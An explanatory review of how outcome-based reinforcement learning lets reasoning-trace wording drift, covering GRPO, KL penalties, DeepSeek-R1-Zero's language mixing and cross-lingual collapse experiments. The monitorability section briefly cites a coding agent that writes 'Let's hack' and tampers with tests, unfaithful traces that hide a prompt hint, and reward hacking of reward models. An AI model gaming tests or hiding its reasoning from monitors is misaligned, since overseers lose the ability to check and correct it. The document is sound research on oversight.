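# Readability and language drift of reasoning traces under outcome-based reinforcement learning

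## What is a reasoning trace, and why does outcome-based training leave its wording free?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. A model may write a line or two of arithmetic to work out the price of twelve pens, while a trace for a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). Most traces look like a person thinking on paper, but some switch between languages, drop grammar, or use ordinary words with private meanings. Researchers call it language drift when training moves a model's wording away from ordinary human language in this way. People have begun to read traces, or have other models read them, to check what an AI system is doing, and a trace that nobody can follow is of little use for this.

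Developers build reasoning models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Many developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The effect on the reasoning trace's wording depends largely on how the attempts are scored.

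### Rewarding the result or the steps

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the result, while process-based supervision scores each step of the working. When a program checks the result, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests, developers call the outcome-based method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of the model trained on its own attempts, filtered only by whether the final number was right. Another imitated solutions written by people. They gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. But among problems with a correct final answer, human raters found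 at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. The raters disagreed enough that both figures are rough, and the figures measure mistakes rather than readability. Still, they show that checking only the final number can let wrong steps through. Unlike answer checking, labeling each step also requires a person to understand the task first, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

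*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models (models that score another model's output) did significantly better with step labels than with outcome labels, whatever the amount of data. Developers of reasoning models have often chosen to check results anyway, for practical reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model, explains that learned reward models of either kind are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing. A rule that compares two numbers takes little computing and is much harder to fool.

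### One update, step by step

The algorithm behind many of these models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with one another. Each attempt i gets a reward r, and from the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage:

advantage of i = (r of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

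Suppose a model is asked, "Pens come in packs of three, and each pack costs $2. What do twelve pens cost?" and writes four traces. The traces here are invented, and the Chinese phrase in one of them means "three to a pack".

| Trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens make four packs of three. Each pack costs $2, so the total is $8. | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| 12 pens 三支一包, 4 包, times 2, so 8 ok | 8 | 1 | +1 |
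| Each pen costs $2, so twelve pens cost $24. | 24 | 0 | −1 |
| Twelve divided by three is four, so the total is $4. | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO assigns each trace's advantage to every token in that trace. The update raises the probability of each token in the first two traces, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of each token in the last two. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change any token's probability.

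The update makes the model more likely to write "Twelve pens make four packs" and, with the same advantage, "12 pens 三支一包". The two wrong traces are in good English, but the update makes their English less likely along with their arithmetic, because no term in the formula refers to wording. Rescaling the reward makes no difference. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system built on GRPO, gives −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, and the normalised advantages in this example would be the same.

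The original objective averages over the tokens of each trace, so a short correct trace is reinforced more strongly per token than a long one. This slightly favours brevity among correct answers, including the use of clipped notes instead of full sentences.

If single-language and mixed-language traces reach the right answer equally often, they collect equal advantages on average, and the reward favours neither. If one style succeeds more often, training favours it. The wording is free in the sense that the reward affects it only through the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace in this respect to a network's activations, the internal numbers that nobody supervises directly and that training shapes only by their contribution to a rewarded answer.

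Real reward rules come close to scoring only the final answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model whose traces occasionally combined English and Chinese, the developers added a format reward to the accuracy reward, which required the model to place its reasoning between two markers. They put no condition on the text between the markers because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

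GRPO can also use scores for individual steps. In the process version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a reward model scores the end of each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the reward model gives muddled steps lower scores, a muddled step could lower the advantage of its own tokens even when the final answer is right. A reward model that judges only whether steps are correct might not penalise muddled ones.

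### What holds the wording near human language

Given all this freedom, one might expect gibberish, and most traces are nothing like gibberish. Several things hold them in place.

Reasoning traces are readable mostly because of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model actually samples, and a model fresh from pretraining samples text that resembles what people write. Korbak and colleagues call this a "natural language prior". They also explain why the trace carries information on hard tasks. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written tokens, because the network has no other way to carry a late result back to its early layers. The model therefore has to use the text as working memory, but that does not fix what the tokens mean. A model could in principle use familiar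 words in senses that no reader could decode, though the language patterns learned in pretraining work against this.

That habit may weaken as reinforcement learning grows. Earlier models were pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so nearly all the pressure on them came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based training adds pressure that does not come from human text, and Korbak and colleagues suspect that a large increase in such training could stop favouring legible traces. However, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite work which finds that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the base model, often by drawing out reasoning patterns the model already has. They stress that a reward can permit drift without causing it.

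Supervised fine-tuning on readable examples constrains wording more directly. It raises the probability of the words in the examples, so a trace in private shorthand scores badly even if its answer is good. Sullivan and Koller, who define drift as a statistical distance from human language, prove that this kind of training puts a finite limit on drift and that outcome-based training does not. But if fine-tuning stops before reinforcement learning begins, it sets the starting point and no longer constrains the wording after that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

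The starting model can still make a large difference to the traces. Uesato and colleagues ran final-answer reinforcement learning on two models, a base model prompted with a handful of examples and a model already fine-tuned on human solutions. When the same method was used to pick the best of many samples from each, raters found errors in 12.4% of the first model's traces that reached the correct answer, and in 3.7% of the second's. The raters disagreed widely, and the errors were again wrong steps, so the result supports the point about wording only by analogy.

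The explicit anchor is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, known as the reference model, and subtracts from the training objective a term that grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from the copy's. For each sampled token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the term as

q − ln q − 1, where q = (reference model's probability of the token) / (trained model's probability of the token)

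If the two models agree, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. Suppose that at some point in an English sentence, the reference model gives a Chinese character a probability of 1%, and training has raised it to 50%. Then q is 0.02 and the term is about 2.9. A coefficient scales the term down before it enters the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, which makes the penalty on that token about 0.12, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, which makes it about 0.003. Both are small compared with the advantage of 1 for a correct answer in the pen example.

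Developers have found other ways to weaken the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and some have dropped it. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps its developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same method and explains that the penalty can otherwise come to dominate the objective as training goes on, and the model stops improving. *DAPO* omits the penalty as unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, also drops it and adds that the benefit does not justify the computing power needed for a second copy of the model.

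*Scaling Up RL* disputes the general case for removing the penalty. It notes that the argument often concerns base models without supervised fine-tuning, and it keeps the penalty to keep training stable and the model's samples varied. Both sides are concerned with how to train well, and neither gives readability as a reason for its choice. Any protection the penalty gave to wording was therefore a side effect, and developers could remove the penalty without deciding anything about wording.

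The penalty is poorly suited to that purpose in any case. It applies to every kind of departure from the reference model, so it discourages a useful new habit of double-checking as well as a slide into shorthand. It also only keeps the model close to what the reference model would write. DeepSeek's base model had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese, and a model can switch between the two while staying fairly close to such a reference.

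### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Readable wording is only one of the things that people want from a trace, and the literature has separate names for the others.

Legibility is how well a reader can follow the text. Someone who reads only English can follow about half of the mixed-language pen trace, while someone who also reads Chinese can follow all of it, so a measure of legibility has to specify the reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a human with the user's language abilities can follow the reasoning unaided. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility but define the term differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

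Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace describes what produced the answer. For example, the prompt for a multiple-choice question might mention that a professor favours option B. If the model picks B because of that remark, but its trace gives a textbook derivation of B and never mentions the professor, the trace is unfaithful even though every sentence is legible. Since nobody can observe the underlying computation directly, researchers test for faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for instance, measures how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question.

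Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the trace and the model's actions what the model is doing or about to do. A coding agent that writes "Let's hack" and then tampers with the tests is monitorable in that instance, even if the rest of its trace is clipped and ungrammatical. Legibility helps but is not enough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility as one aspect of monitorability, alongside coverage, which is roughly whether the trace contains the reasoning the answer required. The paper leaves open whether an AI monitor might understand traces that people cannot.

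A monitor can also fail when the trace is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that the reasoning or the task may be too difficult for the monitor to judge. In its security experiment, a jury of language models performed inadequately even with the reference answer, though domain experts or better tools might have done better. Anyone who claims that traces are monitorable therefore needs to specify the monitor.

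### Where the term "language drift" comes from

Researchers met the problem before reasoning models existed, in systems where two artificial agents had to get something done by talking.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small recurrent neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against each other, with the points they won as the reward. The researchers found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", so they froze one. They gave the other a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. Its dialogue still differed statistically from human dialogue, but they cautioned that this did not necessarily mean worse English, since an agent that bargains differently will also say different things.

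Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used the term "language drift", which is still in use, in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, and measured the effect in a translation task. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned their languages beforehand, and the reward depended only on the German. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

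In the same experiment, the researchers also froze the first agent, so that its English could not change, and trained only the second. This raised the German score to 22.37, so most of the gain did not require drift. When they trained both agents but also rewarded the first for plausible English, the English score recovered to at least 21.63 and the German score rose further, to at least 26.88. Adding a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene raised both scores again in most versions, so in this small system readable language and task success improved together.

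Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, classified language drift by type. In their task, a speaker described one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick the one described.

- In structural drift the grammar goes. A captioning model that the researchers tuned on the reward alone produced "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over.
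- Semantic drift changes what words refer to: a different speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- In pragmatic drift the sentence stays fluent and true, but the listener takes more from it than a person would. One speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike wore a hat in both pictures. Its trained partner chose correctly, and a human could only guess.

A KL penalty reduced the drift. Without it, the tuned captioning model succeeded 82% of the time with the listener it had trained with and 62% with people, where chance is 50%. With the penalty, it succeeded 79% and 69% of the time. A speaker that learned from reward alone reached 98% with its partner and exactly chance with people, which is unsurprising because it had never learned English. Of the three kinds of drift, pragmatic drift is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to check text by reading it, because it appeared even when the speaker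 could only choose among captions written by people, so a fluency test would not have detected it.

Those systems were trained in essentially the same way as today's reasoning models. They first learned from human language and were then rewarded for success, regardless of how their words read. The remedies for drift also have modern counterparts in the KL penalty and supervised training on human text. The differences are large, however. The early agents were small recurrent networks that exchanged short messages about toy tasks, and they had learned far less about language than a modern pretrained model. Their messages were also written for a partner, and much of the drift came from the two agents adapting to each other, whereas a reasoning model's trace is read mainly by the model itself. This could make drift less likely, because there is no second agent with which to form a private code,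 or more likely, because the same network writes and reads the trace, so training changes how it does both.

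## What happened to the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and other open models?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known reasoning model with hard-to-read traces. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released it in January 2025 alongside the more polished DeepSeek-R1 and published the weights (the trained parameters) of both. DeepSeek described the defects in R1-Zero's text in a few sentences and gave no figures for how often they occurred. The most detailed measurements of language drift in open models come from smaller experiments by other researchers.

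### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. In September 2025 the company published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to the article's supplement, DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reinforcement learning questions were all in Chinese or English, the base model's two main languages. There were about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

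The developers put each question into a fixed template. It describes an assistant that first thinks through the problem and then answers, and it asks for tags around each part. It does not specify how to reason or in which language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers kept the template this simple to observe what the model developed by itself. The published template is in English, so Chinese questions presumably came with English instructions.

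The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the use of the tags. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, so it was never trained on example answers chosen for their clarity.

The method worked very well on the tasks it rewarded. In the first version of the report, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final figure in the *Nature* supplement is 77.9%, compared with 37.8% for the average human competitor. The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

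Some changes in wording left the text readable. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" during training and found they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. If these are raw counts, longer traces account for at least part of the rise. Because GRPO credits every token of a correct trace, a word can also become common without having helped produce the correct answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, makes a similar point about tangents and dead ends in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*.

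### What DeepSeek reported about readability

DeepSeek names two defects in R1-Zero, "poor readability, and language mixing". The fullest explanation in *DeepSeek-R1* is that the model's content "is often not suitable for reading" because responses may mix languages or lack formatting that highlights the answer for users. A trace in plain English could therefore count as poorly readable just because it has no headings or bold text, even if a patient reader could follow all of it.

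R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek says it chose the first-person voice for R1's training examples because users find it more engaging, and warns that this voice may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero "occasionally" combined languages within one trace and that its content was "often" unsuitable for reading, but gives no rate for either, so their frequencies are hard to compare. The *Nature* article attributes the language mixing to the base model's multilingual pretraining, whereas the supplement says only that this "might be the cause". The explanation is plausible, since a model cannot easily switch to a language it has never learned. To test it, DeepSeek would have had to repeat the training on a base model with a different balance of languages.

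DeepSeek observed that R1's traces also "often" mixed languages, even though it had fine-tuned the model on readable examples before reinforcement learning. The mixing was particularly common when the training questions were in more than one language. DeepSeek then added a reward for language consistency, but still found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" after that stage. It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using the rest as training data.

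DeepSeek published very little of the raw reasoning text. *DeepSeek-R1* prints only one R1-Zero trace, which comes from an intermediate version of the model and has parts cut out. In it, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The excerpt is in ordinary English and easy to follow, so it does not illustrate the defects. Neither do the eight listings in the supplement, which are prompts and polished examples of fine-tuning data.

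In the Hugging Face discussion thread *readability and language mixing issues*, a user named unakar said they had tested "many samples" and found the output "quite normal", and asked whether anyone had evidence of these issues. The only reply came from a user who had seen mixed languages. Neither user said how many samples they had looked at or described the prompts.

This disagreement is compatible with DeepSeek's word "occasionally". If one trace in fifty mixed languages, someone who read twenty traces would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mixing. The rate may also depend on the prompts, and could differ between simple questions in English and hard ones in Chinese. The thread is weak evidence in both directions, but it suggests that some of R1-Zero's traces were readable.

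### Reports on other open models

Alibaba's Qwen team mentioned the problem before DeepSeek did. When it released the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, it warned in the model card that the model might mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly. The team did not say how often this happened or give an example.

DeepSeek also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen's smaller 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the resulting model's benchmark scores but does not describe how readable its traces were. The company measured language consistency in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned by imitating R1's outputs. A graph in the *Nature* supplement shows that this model's consistency gradually declined during further reinforcement learning without a language reward. This is better evidence than the remarks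 about R1-Zero because it follows one model over time. The decline also happened in a model that began with readable traces.

### The cross-lingual collapse experiments

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures language drift much more extensively. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained small models with GRPO on one language at a time and rewarded only correct answers. They wanted each model to reason in the language of the question.

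The main experiment used OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), which was trained mostly on English, and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion), which were trained on a wider range of languages. All three were already instruction-tuned, unlike the base model from which R1-Zero was trained.

To track the language of a trace, the researchers removed the mathematical notation and sorted the remaining words by script, counting Hangul as Korean, Cyrillic as Ukrainian, and Latin letters as English. The target word ratio is the share of words in the intended language. The measure is crude, since a unit such as "km" counts as English in any trace, but it is easy to apply to thousands of traces.

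The table shows the target word ratio on GSM8K test questions before and after training. The starting values are calculated from the changes that the researchers report.

| Language of the questions | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
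| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

In seven of the fifteen runs the intended language all but disappeared and English took its place. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. In Llama's Ukrainian run it happened abruptly, between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy jumped over the same period. By the end of training, accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%. (An appendix implies that Llama began with about 98% Ukrainian words instead of 83%, but the final figure is 0.3% in both places.)

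Accuracy rose in every run, and it rose most in the seven where the language collapsed. Those runs gained 17.1 to 45.4 percentage points, while the other eight gained 1.3 to 16.3. Part of this gap reflects the models' starting accuracy in each language. Before training, OLMo solved 70.8% of the problems in English but only 6.6% in Korean, so it had much to gain by switching to English. But Llama's Thai run gained 16.3 points while its traces stayed 84% Thai, so a model could also improve substantially without switching languages.

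### How correct answers pull a trace into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* traces the collapse to the attempts that a model samples during training. Suppose a model answers a Korean question several times, mostly in Korean but once or twice in English. If the English attempts are right more often, GRPO reinforces them more often, so the next batch contains more English and the cycle repeats. The paper shows two such attempts at a Korean puzzle about the ages of two brothers, one in Korean and one in English. Both reach 32 and earn full reward.

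A further test on a larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, supports this account. The researchers gave the model the same problems in English and in Chinese. Before training on Chinese questions, it solved 35.8% of the problems only when they were in English. After training, that share fell to 9.9%, while the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. The model could now solve most of the problems in Chinese that it could already solve in English, as one would expect if it had learned to answer Chinese questions by reasoning in English. Better Chinese reasoning could produce the same pattern, but by then the model's traces contained almost no Chinese.

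It is less clear why some languages survived. The researchers argue that languages with little pretraining text are the most vulnerable, and the results for Chinese and Japanese in the two multilingual models fit that. But Llama lost Ukrainian and kept Thai, while Qwen did the reverse, so scarcity of text cannot be the whole explanation. Another factor may be how much English the traces contained before training. In both models, the language that collapsed had the most, at 16.0% for Llama in Ukrainian and 9.4% for Qwen in Thai. A model that already slips into English has more chances to be rewarded for it. The evidence for this is only two cases, and the appendix contradicts Llama's starting figure for Ukrainian.

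### What made the drift worse

The balance of languages in pretraining mattered more than model size. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo ended with 0.3% Chinese words after training on Chinese, and 0.2% Korean words after training on Korean. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed above 90% in both languages.

Harder problems could cause a collapse in an otherwise stable run. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K alone, Qwen's traces were 94.0% Korean. With more difficult problems from another dataset mixed in, the share was 14.5% after the same number of steps. On MATH500, a harder test, the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Developers train reasoning models on hard problems because easy ones improve them little, so this result is probably more relevant to large models than the stability on GSM8K alone.

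The collapsed Qwen model also used English outside mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, its traces were 23.4% Korean, compared with 71.6% for the version trained only on GSM8K. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, 33.4% against 31.5%, so English helped much less than it did on hard maths.

The sampling settings used to generate attempts also had a large effect. At the default settings, a model chooses words in proportion to their probability, so it sometimes chooses unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature makes likely words even more likely, and lowering a setting called top-p excludes the least likely words. Either change kept Llama's Ukrainian traces above 80% Ukrainian. This fits the sampling explanation, because a model that rarely writes in English is rarely rewarded for it.

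### The price of keeping the language

The researchers tried several remedies on Llama's Ukrainian run, including a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's. Each attempt earned its usual reward for correctness plus half its target word ratio:

total reward = correctness + 0.5 × share of words in Ukrainian

An attempt written entirely in Ukrainian would therefore earn 0.5 if its answer was wrong and 1.5 if it was correct, while a correct attempt entirely in English would earn 1. Correctness still counted for more than language. A second version gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the trace had more than ten tokens. The length requirement stopped the model from earning the bonus with only a few words. The researchers also tried replacing attempts that were at least half English with new samples, and training on several languages at once.

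| Llama 3.2 on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| Correctness reward only | 0.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian traces | 85.0% | 62.1% |
| Discarding mostly English attempts | 88.0% | 63.8% |
| Top-p lowered to 0.8 | 81.9% | 64.2% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.8 | 81.2% | 65.6% |
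| Training on Ukrainian and Korean | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 79.6% | 63.5% |

The language-consistency reward prevented the collapse, but accuracy ended 8.4 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Training with the language reward still produced about half of the accuracy gain that the correctness reward produced alone. The remedies that preserved Ukrainian used quite different methods, but all ended with accuracy between 62% and 66%. The differences among them are close to what chance could produce on a test of about 1,300 questions. Most likely, this range is roughly how well the model could learn to reason in Ukrainian, and the extra accuracy under the correctness reward alone came from using English.

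Supervised fine-tuning on translated solutions also kept the language stable, with Qwen's traces staying about 97% Korean even when the training examples included the harder problems. This is expected, since the method directly rewards reproducing the wording of the examples. But the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MATH500 reached only 30.9%, compared with 46.7% for the model that had switched to English.

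### Mixing languages or switching between them

A trace that switches entirely to another language poses a different problem for readers than one that mixes languages. One of the collapsed models received a Japanese question about roses and dahlias in a vase and answered entirely in fluent English. Someone who reads English can follow every step, but the student who asked in Japanese may not be able to. The trace also calls the dahlias daisies, which did not change the total of 15 flowers and so would not have affected the reward.

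*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also describes traces that mix languages mildly. In a Korean solution about the profit from a lemon tree, the headings are in English ("Initial Investment", "Annual Revenue") and the sentences under them are in Korean. Other traces keep algorithm names, such as Dijkstra, in Latin script. These habits explain much of the leftover English in models that did not collapse, and most bilingual readers would hardly notice them.

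An average word ratio cannot always distinguish wholesale switches to another language from language mixing within traces. A ratio of 50% could mean that half the traces are entirely in English, or that every trace changes language mid-sentence. A ratio near 0% does not have this ambiguity, so the seven collapsed runs were largely wholesale switches.

DeepSeek, by contrast, describes R1-Zero as combining languages within a single trace. The collapse experiments explain why a model would move to the language in which it solves more problems, but not why a model trained extensively in both Chinese and English would alternate between them. Researchers could find out how R1-Zero behaves by running the public weights on matched Chinese and English questions and computing the word ratio for each trace.

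## Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Bilingual people often switch languages mid-conversation or even mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching, and anyone who knows both languages can follow them. They do it when the other language has a more precise word, or to save effort. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen model whose developers had warned of unexpected switching. One Chinese trace includes "因为除法会 undefined", meaning "because the division becomes undefined". The English word is exact, whereas one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another "not yet defined". The English word also takes one token instead of two.

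Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Some think it is a useful shortcut, and point out that R1 lost a little accuracy when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. Others think it is noise that appears when a model is struggling. Preventing mixing should lower accuracy if it is a shortcut, and leave accuracy the same or raise it if it is noise.

### When models mix languages

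Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested twelve models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs). Some questions were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the model must work out which. The puzzles came in six languages and seven levels of difficulty, set by the number of characters (two to eight). The other questions were multiple-choice and covered 18 subjects in 15 languages.

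The researchers identified the language of each line and measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when all lines are in one language and rises as the lines spread over more languages. Models mixed languages least when the question was in English or Chinese. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model wrote traces in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when given Arabic puzzles. Final answers were mostly in the language of the question.

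Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the same model, entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Entropy was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, even though the models were not clearly less accurate there.

The entropy measure is imperfect because it counted lines as unknown when the language detector could not label them confidently, and many of those lines mix languages. The researchers also seem to have pooled the languages of all traces before computing entropy. If so, entropy, like the target word ratio, cannot always distinguish traces written entirely in another language from traces that mix languages.

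Li and colleagues ran related models on Chinese and English versions of MATH500 to find out which stage of training produces language mixing. The table shows how often the models switched languages on the Chinese version.

| Model | Latest type of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
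| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 |

On the English version, each of these models switched languages in at most 0.6% of problems. On the Chinese version, the models trained with RLVR generally switched most, and Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers mixing. They call this conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other stages of training.

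R1-Zero switched languages less than R1, although DeepSeek had rewarded only R1 for language consistency. The researchers think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. Less varied sampling also reduced switching in the cross-lingual collapse experiments.

Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints from a GRPO run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. Up to step 800, mixed responses earned higher average rewards than single-language ones (for example, 0.52 against 0.39 at step 400), so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored slightly higher, 0.61 against 0.56, but few remained. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have had as few as 64 responses.

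### Are mixed-language answers less accurate?

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Logic-RL* that mixing languages significantly reduces reasoning ability, and recommended penalising it. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, all in English. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and Chinese words began to appear in its English responses. They based their conclusion on the finding that responses containing certain foreign words generally earned lower rewards than those without them.

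This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder puzzles. Models also get more of those puzzles wrong, so mixed responses would score lower on average even if mixing did no harm. The analysis behind the conclusion also found that responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower, a difference the hyphen is unlikely to have caused. Xie and colleagues themselves speculate that some Chinese tokens might put the model into a useful internal state.

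Other correlations suggest that mixing may help. *x1* (2026) compared a model's responses with those of the model it was built from. On a multilingual version of the AIME competition, responses that mixed languages more than the original model's showed a net gain of 0.85%, while those that mixed less gained 0.11%. On easier school problems, the two gains were almost equal.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which analysed more than 80,000 traces, suggests that the kind of mixing matters. Semantically accurate switches, a fairly even balance of languages, and reasoning mostly in English were each associated with correct answers, while dense switching was associated with wrong ones. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites another study in which the link between a feature of the trace and accuracy varied by language and sometimes reversed.

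Models have some trouble reading text that mixes languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), accuracy fell by about 11% on average when the questions mixed languages. This result may not apply to reasoning traces, where the model itself produces the language switches.

### Forcing a model to use one script

To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, researchers have to change how much a model mixes. Wang and colleagues did this with three distilled models of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They blocked every token outside the permitted script while a model wrote its trace, then let it write the final answer freely. The table shows average accuracy on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. Han is the script of Chinese characters.

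| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did much better in Latin script, which here probably means mostly English. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Hindi rose from 33% to 71%. However, even without any restriction, the full DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level of difficulty, so a stronger model would have much less to gain.

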